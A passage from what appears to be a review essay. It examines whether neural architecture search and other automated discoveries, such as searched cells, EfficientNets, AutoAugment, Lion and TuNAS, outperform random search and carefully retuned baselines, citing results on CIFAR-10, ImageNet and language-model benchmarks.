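| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
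| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.37 | −3.44 | −0.89 | −0.20 | 2.87 | −0.01 |
| Sport8 | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.67 | −1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.05 |
| MIT67 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 0.13 | −0.66 | 1.48 | 0.05 | −1.53 |
| Flowers102 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.47 | −2.48 | 0.70 | −0.16 | −0.13 |

Thirteen of the 40 entries are negative, so the search did worse than random sampling in about a third of cases. The average entry is 0.14 per cent. Only PDARTS, a refinement of DARTS, improved on random sampling on every dataset. With eight runs on each side, entries near zero are within the noise, so their signs mean little.

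The methods look better on CIFAR-10 than on the other four datasets, with seven of the eight showing a gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because developers had tuned the settings of most methods on CIFAR-10. CNAS had the largest gain there but the worst average over the other four datasets. NAO's gain of 0.44 per cent is probably real, since it closely matches the 0.42 points that Yu and colleagues measured, but NAO gained nothing on any of the other four. A gain on CIFAR-10, the standard benchmark for development, was thus a poor guide to gains elsewhere. The ENAS gain did not reappear from one study to the other, perhaps because the two groups had used different search spaces for ENAS.

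### The training protocol moved accuracy more than the search did

Yang and colleagues noticed that random baselines varied between methods by much more than any method improved on its own baseline. They suspected that differences in training protocols explained this, so they trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 under ten protocols.

Under the simplest protocol, each network trained for 600 epochs with no extra techniques. Under the fullest, the networks were wider and trained for 1,500 epochs with cutout, AutoAugment (automatically chosen distortions of the training images), DropPath (randomly dropping connections during training) and an auxiliary tower (a second output partway through the network). Average accuracy was more than three percentage points higher under the fullest protocol, while the largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points.

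Widening changes the network as well as its training, so the three points do not measure training alone. But the comparison is lopsided, and none of the difference came from search. The best of the eight random networks reached 98.15% under the fullest protocol, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. The same techniques had a similar effect on ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network.

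An accidental comparison between the two studies also suggests that the accuracy came from something other than the search. Random architectures in the DARTS space averaged about 96.4% in Yu and colleagues' study and 97.03% in Yang and colleagues' study. The two groups trained for the same number of epochs but used different optimisers and somewhat different techniques. The difference of about 0.6 points between these unsearched networks is larger than the gain from any search in Yu and colleagues' study. A paper that compared its searched network with another laboratory's random baseline could therefore report a gain of that size even if the search had contributed nothing.

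#### How little the architectures differ

On average, 214 random architectures reached 97.03% accuracy when fully trained with the usual DARTS techniques. Their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS network, at 97.24%, is within one standard deviation of the average, and a random draw would beat it fairly often.

When candidates are this close, chance has a large influence on which one looks best. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures twice, changing only the seed. Accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39, and the two rankings agreed at a τ of only 0.48. Weight sharing makes rankings in the DARTS space worse, but even if every candidate were trained separately and in full, a second round of training would partly reorder them.

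Yang and colleagues trained another 32 architectures at two depths, because many methods search with a shallow network and then build a deeper one. The rankings at the two depths had a correlation of 0.54, and some architectures moved by 18 places. Changing the random seed reshuffled the ranking at least as much, so training noise could explain most of this depth gap, although they call it "a real phenomenon".

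The choice of operations, which is much of what these methods search over, mattered little. Yang and colleagues built a deliberately poor version of the search space with cruder operations, such as plain 11 × 11 filters, and trained 56 random architectures from it. Average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed layout around the operations probably accounted for most of the accuracy.

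Wan and Ru (2022), in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, examined the cells that many search strategies had found. Large parts of a cell could change with little effect on accuracy, and the parts that mattered tended to follow a few simple patterns. Random architectures constrained to include those patterns matched or beat the best searched ones.

### Randomly wired networks

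If the search space matters so much, a new space with almost no search should also do well. Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) tested this on ImageNet in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*. They generated random graphs using three standard mathematical methods and turned them into networks. Every node adds up its inputs with adjustable weights, applies the same type of filter and passes the result on, so only the wiring varies.

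Their most successful recipe, the Watts–Strogatz model, works like this:

1. Place 32 nodes in a ring.
2. Connect each node to its nearest neighbours, two on either side in the best version.
3. Go round the ring and, with a probability of 0.75, redirect each connection to a random node.

Xie and colleagues call such a recipe a network generator. They tried a few settings for each generator, sampled five networks from each and reported the average of all five rather than the best one. The table compares networks from the winning generator with other small networks that need similar computation.

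| Network | Origin | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-C | Search | 75.7% |
| ShuffleNet v2 | Hand-designed | 74.9% |
| Random wiring, average of five | Hand-designed generator | 74.7% |
| MobileNet v2 | Hand-designed | 74.7% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Search | 74.5% |
| NASNet-A | Search | 74.0% |
| DARTS | Search | 73.1% |

An average random network thus beat the best-known networks found by search, except for one version of AmoebaNet. Two hand-designed networks did at least as well as the average random network. With more computation, random wiring reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50, and then 80.1%, compared with 78.8% for the deeper ResNet-101, though the random networks had more weights. Among the largest networks, the searched ones were more accurate. NASNet-A reached 82.7% and AmoebaNet-A 82.8%, while random wiring reached 81.6% with about two thirds of the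 computation and shorter training.

The comparison somewhat favours random wiring, because Xie and colleagues chose their generator using the same ImageNet images they used for the final scores, whereas the NASNet cell came from a search on CIFAR-10. But each generator had only one or two settings, which left little room for overfitting.

The differences between generators are the strongest evidence in the study, because computation was nearly constant. After 100 epochs, average accuracy ranged from 70.7% for the worst generator to 73.8% for the best. Networks from the same generator typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points. Choosing the best generator instead of the worst could therefore gain about three points, while picking the best network from a given generator could gain only a fraction of a point.

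*Neural Architecture Generator Optimization* (2020) used automated search to tune the settings of an architecture generator rather than a single architecture. Search may well help more at that level, since that is where the candidates differ.

### What people had built in before the search began

Xie and colleagues stress that both their random networks and NAS still contain a good deal of human design. In the NASNet space, every cell must take its inputs from the two cells before it and join all unused outputs at the end. The controller cannot change these rules, the number of blocks, the stacking of the cells or the list of operations. Xie and colleagues see these constraints as optimisation done before the search, which they say explains why random search does so well in these spaces.

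On CIFAR-10, the 2016 search by Zoph and Le ended with an error of 3.65%. Networks drawn at random from the DARTS space and trained under the protocol of Yang and colleagues average 2.97%. In between, people had designed better search spaces and added training techniques such as cutout. Most of the improvement was available to anyone who drew a network at random from the new space and trained it with the new techniques.

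It is hard to divide the credit more exactly between the search space and the training protocol, because each depends on the other. The finding that training matters more than architecture comes from a space with hardly any bad architectures, on a dataset where accuracy was already around 97 per cent. Finding a good architecture is worth a lot when candidates differ widely in quality. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* describes a test on six more varied tasks. A language model proposed a first architecture for each task, and the system then used 160 evaluations either to tune only the training or to change both training and architecture. Changing both gave a much larger improvement on five of the six tasks. On a task built from tiled CIFAR-10 images, tuning the training lowered the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while changing both lowered it to 11.2%.

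The same experiments support the view that the accuracy came from the search space. On the tiled images, random search with 160 evaluations reached an error of 11.3% in a space built by the language model. In einspace, a far broader space that people had assembled from basic operations, the error was 69.1% even with 1,000 evaluations of random search. Part of the gap comes from the training settings, which the model had also chosen. People still wrote the prompts, set the budgets and decided what form the space should take. But the model did most of the kind of design work that had made earlier search spaces so good, so we can no longer conclude from a tie between random search and a cleverer strategy that people deserve the credit.

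## Did other automated discoveries hold up against well-tuned competitors?

Random search and random sampling test the search strategy. Several groups have tested what the search found by tuning the older method as carefully as the new one. They have done this for four automated discoveries: a recurrent cell, a family of image networks, a set of rules for distorting training images, and an optimiser (the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training).

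A score depends both on the artefact and on the settings used to train it. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, therefore write accuracy as a function of architecture, training and noise. Leaving out the noise, let *f*(*a*, *t*) be the score of artefact *a* with training settings *t*. A reported gain then splits into three parts:

$$f(a_{new}, t_{new}) - f(a_{old}, t_{old}) = A + S_{old} - S_{new}$$

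Here *A* is the gap between the two artefacts when each has its own best settings. *S*<sub>old</sub> is the score the old artefact loses by not having its best settings, and *S*<sub>new</sub> is the same loss for the new one. Developers often tune the new artefact at length but take the old one's settings, or even its score, from an earlier paper. This unequal tuning makes *S*<sub>old</sub> large and *S*<sub>new</sub> small, so the reported gain overstates *A*.

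### A searched recurrent cell against the ordinary LSTM

Zoph and Le's 2016 cell had a perplexity of 64.0 on Penn Treebank with 25 million weights and 62.4 with 54 million. Its closest hand-designed rival was a newer cell, for which *Recurrent Highway Networks* (Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues, 2016) reported 65.4. The best earlier LSTM of similar size had 69.0.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested all three cells in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. They gave each model the same number of weights and used an automatic tuner to set six or seven settings. These included the learning rate (the size of each training step), weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and several rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The tuner ran about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

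They also added two datasets. Wikitext-2 is about twice the size of Penn Treebank. Enwik8 is Wikipedia text that the model predicts one character at a time, and its score is in bits per character, where lower is again better.

| Cell | Penn Treebank, as published | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned | Enwik8, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 1.30 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 1.30 |
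| Searched cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 | 1.33 |

The retuned models have 24 million weights on the first two datasets and 46 million on Enwik8.

The searched cell had led the LSTM by 5 points on Penn Treebank, but after retuning it trailed by 1.4. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 is more than chance would produce. But the comparison slightly favoured the LSTM, because Melis and colleagues tried it with one, two and four layers and the searched cell with only one. With one layer each, the LSTM and the searched cell effectively tied, at 59.5 and 59.7. (Pham and colleagues later listed the 59.5 as the tuned LSTM's score.) With only 10 million weights each, the one-layer LSTM was clearly better, at 59.6 against 62.7.

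On Wikitext-2, the LSTM was ahead by 3.9 points even with one layer each. The search had picked its cell by performance on Penn Treebank, and Melis and colleagues suspected the cell had overfitted to that dataset, but they wanted results for deeper versions before drawing that conclusion. On Enwik8, the cell found by the search came last of the three by a small margin.

Retuning improved the searched cell by 4.3 points on Penn Treebank, which is more than the "limited degree" of benefit that Melis and colleagues describe suggests, but it improved the LSTM by 10.7. The earlier LSTM already used the same form of dropout and shared one table of word vectors between its input and output, so neither technique explains the LSTM's gain. Melis and colleagues credit careful specification of the model and better tuning.

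Settings also had to fit the dataset. An LSTM tuned for Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2, compared with 65.9 when tuned for Wikitext-2. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three cells.

The cell found by search worked well. But it only equaled a 1990s design on the dataset used to find it, and it did somewhat worse on the others, so there was little reason to use it.

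### Searched image networks against retrained ResNets

EfficientNets held up better. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, first searched for a small network, B0, using a reward that combined accuracy and the number of arithmetic operations per image. They then enlarged B0 into versions B1 to B7 by a fixed rule. For each rough doubling of computation, they made the network 1.2 times deeper and 1.1 times wider, and the input images 1.15 times larger on each side.

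EfficientNet-B4 reached 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50, a 2015 network that needs a similar number of operations. But that ResNet-50 had been trained with methods that were several years old.

Wightman and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 architecture and changed only its training. They trained for up to 600 epochs instead of 90, distorted the images more strongly, and changed the optimiser and the loss function. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.4%. Almost none of this gain was luck, since 100 runs of a similar recipe with half as many epochs, each with a different seed, all scored within half a point of one another.

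They also trained EfficientNets with the new recipes, without adapting the recipes. B0 scored 77.0%, compared with 77.1% under its original training, and B4 scored 82.4% at best, compared with 82.9%. So the EfficientNets, unlike the ResNet, had already been trained well. B4's lead over ResNet-50 falls from 6.7 points to 2.5 if we compare each network's best result. The true gap may be a little larger, because nobody in this comparison had tuned a modern recipe specifically for B4.

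The searched networks also stayed smaller. Under the longest training recipe, B2 and ResNet-50 both reached 80.4%, but B2 had 9 million weights rather than 26 million and used a quarter of the operations. B2 was slower, however, processing about 1,800 images per second on the same GPU, compared with about 2,500 for ResNet-50.

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) explains why. EfficientNets use layers that do little arithmetic for each piece of data they move in and out of memory, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. The number of operations, which the search had tried to keep low, is therefore a poor guide to speed on this hardware. Barret Zoph, who worked on the 2016 search, co-wrote the paper, so the criticism did not come from people hostile to NAS.

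Bello and Zoph's team worked with larger networks. Better training alone raised the accuracy of a 200-layer ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2%, and two small hand-made changes to the architecture raised it to 83.4%. A 350-layer version matched EfficientNet-B6 at 84.0%. It took 1.1 seconds per training step, compared with 3.0 for B6, and used less than half the memory, although it had 164 million weights to B6's 43 million. B7, the largest EfficientNet, was slightly more accurate than the largest ResNet in the comparison (84.7% against 84.4%) but almost three times slower.

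Some of this slowness came from the rule people had chosen for enlarging the networks, especially its use of very large images. When Bello and colleagues used smaller images, the EfficientNets became faster at a given accuracy, but the ResNets still beat them.

Searched networks then took back the lead in speed. Tan and Le (2021), in *EfficientNetV2*, began by retuning their own earlier work. Training B6 on smaller images roughly doubled its speed and even raised its accuracy from 84.3% to 84.6%. They then ran a new search with the reward

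$$A \cdot S^{-0.07} \cdot P^{-0.05}$$

where *A* is accuracy, *S* the time per training step and *P* the number of weights. One of the resulting networks reached 83.9% with 24 million weights, nearly the same accuracy as the 164-million-weight ResNet. The new networks trained up to four times faster than earlier models, even before Tan and Le added a further training technique that starts with small images and gradually enlarges them.

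The search strategy may deserve little of the credit for this. Before searching, Tan and Le put a faster building block into the early layers of B4 by hand, which increased training speed by 38 per cent and slightly improved accuracy. They also wrote that the new search space was small enough to use either reinforcement learning or "simply random search".

EfficientNets therefore remained useful after their competitors were well tuned. B4 lost more than half of its headline accuracy lead over ResNet-50, but EfficientNets were still more accurate for a given number of weights, which matters when memory to store the model is limited. The lead in speed passed between competing networks twice in two years.

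### Learned image distortions against random ones

Distorting training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, helps a network handle images it has not seen. AutoAugment was the first method to learn a distortion policy automatically. *TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) describes how a controller trained by reinforcement learning, as in the early NAS work, generates a policy specifying which distortions to apply, how often and how strongly. The system trains a small network on a reduced dataset with that policy and uses the network's validation accuracy as the reward. It then uses the best policy to train larger networks. Finding a policy for CIFAR-10 took more than half a GPU-year.

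Two simpler methods followed:

- RandAugment picks *N* distortions at random from a list of 14 for each image, and applies all of them with the same strength *M*. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, set these two numbers by trying out a few combinations. On CIFAR-10 they tried only five.
- TrivialAugment picks one distortion at random for each image and applies it with a random strength. It has no settings to tune.

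The table gives Müller and Hutter's estimates of search cost as multiples of the compute needed to train the final network once. The CIFAR results are for the Wide-ResNet-28-10 network, and the ImageNet results are for ResNet-50.

| Method | Possible policies | Search cost | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distortions, RandAugment study | – | 0 | 96.1% | 81.2% | 76.3% |
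| Standard distortions, TrivialAugment study | – | 0 | 97.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% |
| AutoAugment | 10³² | 40–800 | 97.4% | 82.9% | 77.6% |
| RandAugment | 10² | 4–80 | 97.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| TrivialAugment | 1 | 0 | 97.5% | 84.3% | 78.1% |

Cutting the number of possible policies from 10³² to about 100 barely reduced accuracy, and removing the choice altogether seems to have improved it. A larger search space did not help either, since Population Based Augmentation had 10⁶¹ possible policies and only matched AutoAugment on CIFAR-10.

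Cubuk and colleagues traced part of the problem to the small task used in the search. In their experiments, larger networks and larger datasets needed stronger distortions. A policy learned with a small network on little data is therefore too weak for the larger network and dataset it is meant for. RandAugment is simple enough to tune on the real task. With EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, it reached 85.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for AutoAugment and 84.0% for standard distortions.

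The results in the table come from different laboratories, so differences in training could explain some of the gaps. Müller and Hutter reduced this risk by running AutoAugment, RandAugment and two other methods in their own code. They reproduced or improved on most published results. RandAugment's one clear published advantage over TrivialAugment, on a dataset of house numbers, did not reappear in their runs.

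The two rows for standard distortions show that the baseline had room to improve as well. AutoAugment's 77.6% on ImageNet is 1.3 points above the baseline in the RandAugment study but only 0.4 above the one in the TrivialAugment study. A good part of the apparent gain from learned distortions may therefore have come from a weak baseline, though this comparison is rough because it mixes training protocols.

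AutoAugment's policies improved on standard distortions in every comparison, and on COCO, a test of locating objects in images, they scored up to 0.3 points higher than RandAugment. For classifying images, however, the compute-intensive search for a policy was unnecessary. The useful part was the list of distortions, which people had written for the search and RandAugment reused. TrivialAugment's results in the table also depend on a human choice, a wider range of distortion strengths than RandAugment allowed.

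### A discovered optimiser against tuned AdamW

Finding the optimiser Lion took a substantial search. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used an evolutionary search to look for short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. They started from AdamW, the usual optimiser for large networks, and scored each program by training a small model for up to 20 minutes. The search took the equivalent of about 3,000 days on one TPU, Google's machine-learning chip.

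Good programs were very rare in this search space. The best of more than two million random programs was much worse than AdamW. Chen and colleagues compared evolution with random search and with a search that tuned only AdamW's constants, giving each of these four times as much compute as evolution. Evolution clearly beat both on the small search task, averaged over five runs. Few NAS studies had included such strong controls.

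But doing well on small tasks was no guarantee of doing well on large ones. In many runs, the score on the search task kept rising while performance on a task about 500 times larger began to fall. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks and kept those that still beat the baseline. They then simplified the chosen program by hand. For each weight *w*, Lion does the following:

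$$u = \text{sign}(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g)$$
$$w \leftarrow w - \eta(u + \lambda w)$$
$$m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)g$$

Here *g* is the gradient (how the error changes with the weight), *m* is a running average of past gradients, *η* is the learning rate, and *λ* is the weight decay. *β*₁ and *β*₂ are usually 0.9 and 0.99. Because Lion uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, *u* is +1, −1 or zero. AdamW also keeps a running average of squared gradients to scale its steps, so it stores two extra numbers per weight, while Lion stores one.

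Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut the compute needed for pre-training by up to five times for image models and up to two times for language models. The reduction for language models grew with model size and was largest for a model with 731 million weights. They had tuned the learning rate and weight decay of both optimisers. But when they trained language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on a much larger dataset, Lion had no advantage in perplexity over Adafactor, a relative of AdamW that needs less memory, though it did slightly better on language tasks.

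#### What the 2025 benchmarks found

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested Lion and nine other optimisers against AdamW on language models. For each optimiser, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that helped, and stopped when no further change helped. They ran the full procedure for six combinations of model size and amount of data, and a shorter one for six more.

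They defined speed-up in terms of data. First they fitted a curve that predicts AdamW's final loss from the amount of training data *D*:

$$\hat{L}(D) = \alpha D^{-B} + \beta$$

If another optimiser reaches some loss with a given amount of data, the curve shows how much data AdamW would need to reach it. The speed-up is the ratio of the two amounts.

| Optimiser | Origin | Claimed speed-up | Retested, 0.1 to 0.5 billion weights | Retested, 1.2 billion weights |
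|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | Search | up to 2× | about 1× (at worst 5% slower) | – |
| Sophia | Hand-designed | 2× | no significant speed-up | – |
| Mars | Hand-designed | 2× | under 1.2× on average | – |
| Muon | Hand-designed | 2× | 1.3–1.4× | 1.1× |
| Soap | Hand-designed | 1.4× | 1.3–1.4× | 1.1× |

The weak baseline was enough to explain the missing speed-ups. Several earlier studies had trained AdamW with the learning rate from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could make AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with about 100 million weights. Soap's developers were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and the speed-up they claimed was closest to the retested figure.

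Most of these optimisers were designed by hand, so automated discoveries are not the only ones whose gains shrink under a fair comparison. The remaining gains also became smaller as models grew. At 1.2 billion weights, a model trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on ten language tests and one trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%, so the 1.1-fold speed-up no longer brought better results on those tests. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights if data grew in proportion to model size.

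Lion's position relative to AdamW also worsened with size, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues had reported. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), a second benchmark that trained 2,900 models, found the same trend. Lion did poorly when each training step used few examples. With more examples per step and a slower initial increase in the learning rate, it beat AdamW on a model with 124 million weights. That advantage disappeared at 720 million weights, even though each step used still more examples. Chen and colleagues had reported a twofold saving at almost the same size, on different text.

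Lion remains a reasonable optimiser, since for small language models it performs about as well as tuned AdamW while storing half as many extra numbers. In one of Chen and colleagues' image experiments, this saving halved the number of chips needed. The language benchmarks also do not bear on Lion's image results. Its lead on a standard image transformer shrank from 2.0 percentage points with plain training to 0.65 when training was improved with strong image distortions.

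### Why equal tuning is hard to achieve

Giving both methods the same settings can still bias the comparison. In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them. Wightman and colleagues developed one training recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, and trained both networks with each. ResNet-50 won by 79.9% to 79.6% with the ResNet-50 recipe, but DeiT-S won by 80.4% to 79.2% with the DeiT-S recipe. The fairest single comparison trains each network with its own recipe, which puts DeiT-S ahead by half a percentage point.

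Developers also know their own method best. After months of work on it, they know which settings to try, so a comparison can favour their method without anyone cheating. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) calls this a "familiarity advantage" and gives an example. Lion's developers found that Lion beat AdamW on language models. Sophia's developers then compared all three optimisers on a smaller model and found that AdamW slightly beat Lion, while Sophia beat both.

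Outsiders who tried to tune Lion had mixed success. *No Train No Gain* (2023) followed the advice of Lion's developers and tried 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay on one type of language model. *Adam-mini* (2024) reports that Lion still did worse than AdamW on two small language models after a similar search, and that there was no general guidance on tuning it. But Adam-mini is a competing optimiser, so the same suspicion applies to that result.

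Settings also interact, so a baseline can look fully tuned when it is not. When Bello and colleagues added dropout to their ResNet, accuracy fell by 0.3 points. They kept it and then reduced the weight decay, which raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Someone who rejected every change that did not help immediately would have rejected dropout. Wen and colleagues' one-at-a-time procedure could in principle miss such combinations too, both for AdamW and for its rivals.

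Results also depend on when the optimisers are compared. Wen and colleagues found that some optimisers improve quickly at first and then level off, and that the ranking can change several times as the learning rate falls near the end of training. Stopping a comparison early can therefore lead to the wrong choice of optimiser. This is a particular risk for automated searches, which use short runs to save compute.

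Even careful benchmarks can disagree. Wen and colleagues found that Muon clearly beat Mars, but Semenov and colleagues found Mars ahead. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of examples per training step, which was much smaller in Semenov and colleagues' most heavily tuned experiments, and partly to differences in the learning rates. A method can therefore be well tuned for one set-up and poorly tuned for another, so a retuned comparison is reliable only near the model size, number of examples per step and length of training that were tested.

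## When did search deliver real gains?

Most of the evidence against search strategies comes from CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, and from search spaces that people had already filled with good networks. Defenders of NAS can fairly object that a strategy can add little in such a space. White and colleagues write that NAS has overtaken hand design on many tasks, including some with tight limits on memory or speed. Researchers at Google compared guided search with random search on tasks of this kind.

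### Phone networks in three search spaces

Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, looked for networks that classify ImageNet pictures accurately and run on a phone within a fixed time. Hanxiao Liu had also led the work on DARTS, so the team had a stake in the answer. Their method, TuNAS, keeps a probability for every option and repeats four steps:

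1. Draw an architecture according to the current probabilities.
2. Estimate its accuracy *Q* on one batch of validation images, using shared weights, and estimate its running time *T*.
3. Combine the two into a reward, and make choices that led to high rewards more likely.
4. Train the shared weights that this architecture uses on one batch of training images.

The reward is

$$r = Q + \beta\left|\frac{T}{T_0} - 1\right|$$

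where *T*₀ is the target time and *β* is negative, so the reward falls if the network is slower or faster than the target. MnasNet, an earlier search for phone networks, had multiplied *Q* by (*T*/*T*₀)<sup>*β*</sup> instead. With that reward, Bender and colleagues typically needed seven searches with different values of *β* to get a network of the right speed.

They used three search spaces. In the smallest, with about 10²¹ architectures, the search chooses each layer's filter size and internal width, but people had set the number of output channels, using values close to MnasNet's. In the middle one (10²⁸), the search also chooses the output channels. The largest (10⁴³) builds on MobileNetV3, a later phone network, and offers up to 252 options per layer.

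Random search drew architectures within a millisecond of the target time, trained each for 90 epochs and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. Searching fifty candidates this way took about 85 hours on a 32-core TPU machine, compared with 8 to 13 hours for one TuNAS search. Each method was run five times, and the winners were trained for 360 epochs and tested on images not used in the selection.

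| Search space | Average random network (validation) | Best of 250 random (validation) | TuNAS (validation) | Best of 50 random (test) | TuNAS (test) | Best earlier network (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 74.1% | 75.6% | 76.3% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| 10²⁸ | 72.1% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 73.2% | 75.3% | 74.8% |
| 10⁴³ | 71.7% | 74.9% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

TuNAS beat random search by 1.0, 2.1 and 1.7 percentage points on the test images. Accuracy varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points between repeated runs, so luck doesn't explain the gaps.

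This random baseline trained every candidate at length, a practice Li and Talwalkar had criticized. But going from 50 to 250 candidates raised validation accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.3 points and still left random search 0.7 to 1.7 points behind. Screening more candidates with less compute each would probably have closed the gap only slowly. The random baseline also did not use weight sharing, so the margin reflects both scoring candidates with less compute and choosing them better.

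The margin grew in the middle space mainly because random search got worse. Compared with the smallest space, TuNAS gained 0.3 points and random search lost 0.8. The practical benefit of TuNAS was that people no longer had to pick good channel numbers in advance. When Bender and colleagues set these numbers by two simple doubling rules and searched over everything else, the networks reached 73.5% and 74.0%. When the search also chose the channel numbers, it reached 75.3%.

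TuNAS scored between 0.5 points above and 0.1 points below the best earlier networks, which were themselves found at least partly by search. In the largest search space, searching four times as long put TuNAS 0.1 points ahead. On the COCO object-detection test, a TuNAS network scored 22.5 and MobileNetV3 scored 22.0 at the same speed. That comparison included only existing networks, so it supports the network TuNAS found but provides little evidence about the search strategy.

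#### Searched and hand-designed phone networks

Bender and colleagues also retrained the earlier phone networks under one protocol. The accuracy of MobileNetV2, which was designed by hand, rose from its published 72.0% to 73.3%, while MnasNet's stayed at 74.5%. Equal training cut MnasNet's lead from 2.5 points to 1.2. Even the smaller lead slightly overstates MnasNet's advantage, because MnasNet takes about 85 milliseconds per image and MobileNetV2 takes 77.

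MobileNetV3 reached 75.3% accuracy in 58.5 milliseconds, about two points more accurate and a quarter faster than the retrained MobileNetV2. Its design combined search with manual changes, so search explains only part of the gain. Still, the searched phone networks kept their advantage over retrained baselines, unlike the 2016 recurrent cell.

### How much room was there above random search?

The NAS-Bench-101 table of trained image networks makes it possible to measure what random search leaves behind. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search*, did this 600 times per method. (This is not the team that benchmarked optimisers, but three of its members also worked on TuNAS.)

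They first worked out what a search with unlimited compute could achieve. Such a search would train every network once and keep the one with the best validation score, and its pick would have an average test accuracy of 94.18%. The best test accuracy in the table is 94.32%, but validation scores can't reliably identify that network. (The 95.06% that Yu and colleagues give for the best network is probably a validation accuracy.) Random search with 2,000 networks averaged 93.66%, which leaves 0.52 points for a better search method to gain.

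Wen and colleagues then tested the evolutionary method of Real and colleagues and a simple method of their own, the Neural Predictor:

1. Train 172 randomly drawn architectures.
2. Fit a classifier that recognises architectures likely to score below 91%, and discard those.
3. Fit a second model that predicts the accuracy of the rest from their structure.
4. Train the architectures with the highest predictions and keep the one with the best validation score.

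| Method | Networks trained | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2,000 | 93.66% |
| Evolution | 2,000 | 93.97% |
| Evolution | 5,000 | 94.04% |
| Neural Predictor | about 220 | 94.04% |
| Neural Predictor | about 1,000 | close to 94.18% |
| Best validation score in the table | 423,624 | 94.18% |

Evolutionary search achieved 60 per cent of the possible improvement with 2,000 networks. The predictor achieved almost three quarters with about 220 networks and nearly all of it with 1,000. Both methods clearly beat random search on average, but given the reported variation between runs, a single evolutionary search would beat a single random search only about four times in five.

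The comparison between the predictor and evolution is less even, because Wen and colleagues tried several training-sample sizes for the predictor on this same table, while evolution ran with its published settings. The choice of predictor also mattered, since a plain neural network still beat evolution but a convolutional one did little better than random search.

On ImageNet, in the smallest TuNAS space, the predictor and random search each used 256 trained networks. The predictor found more accurate networks than random search at the same speed. It matched a weight-sharing search but needed 47.5 times as much compute.

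On NAS-Bench-101, search methods could beat random search by half a percentage point of accuracy, a real but modest gain that removes about 8 per cent of the errors random search leaves. The difference might not matter to a user who needs one decent network, but it should matter to someone comparing search strategies, because a strategy that only tied with random search there would have missed a gain that other methods could reach.

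### Making large language models cheaper to run

Developers have recently used NAS to cut the cost of running trained language models. These models are often built as stacks of identical layers, which makes training stable but wastes computation afterwards. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024), from the chip company NVIDIA, starts with an 80-layer Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. Puzzle allows six options for the attention part and nine for the feed-forward part, including smaller versions and leaving the part out. That gives 54 combinations per layer and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models.

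No search could train even a tiny fraction of these, so Puzzle breaks the problem into parts:

1. Train every replacement part separately to imitate the part it would replace.
2. Put each replacement into the original model on its own, and measure how far the model's predictions move.
3. Measure the memory and running time of each replacement on the intended chip.
4. Use a mathematical solver to choose one option per layer, so that the summed damage is as small as possible within the limits on memory and speed.
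5. Train the assembled model to imitate the original.

The solver takes only seconds to run. The resulting model has 51 billion weights, generates text up to 2.17 times faster per chip, and keeps 98.4% of the original's accuracy across a range of tests. The final training used 45 billion tokens (pieces of text), compared with 15 trillion for the original.

Bercovich and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the layers under nearly the same speed constraint. The scores below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%.

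| How the layers were chosen | Training after assembly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | None | 78.4% |
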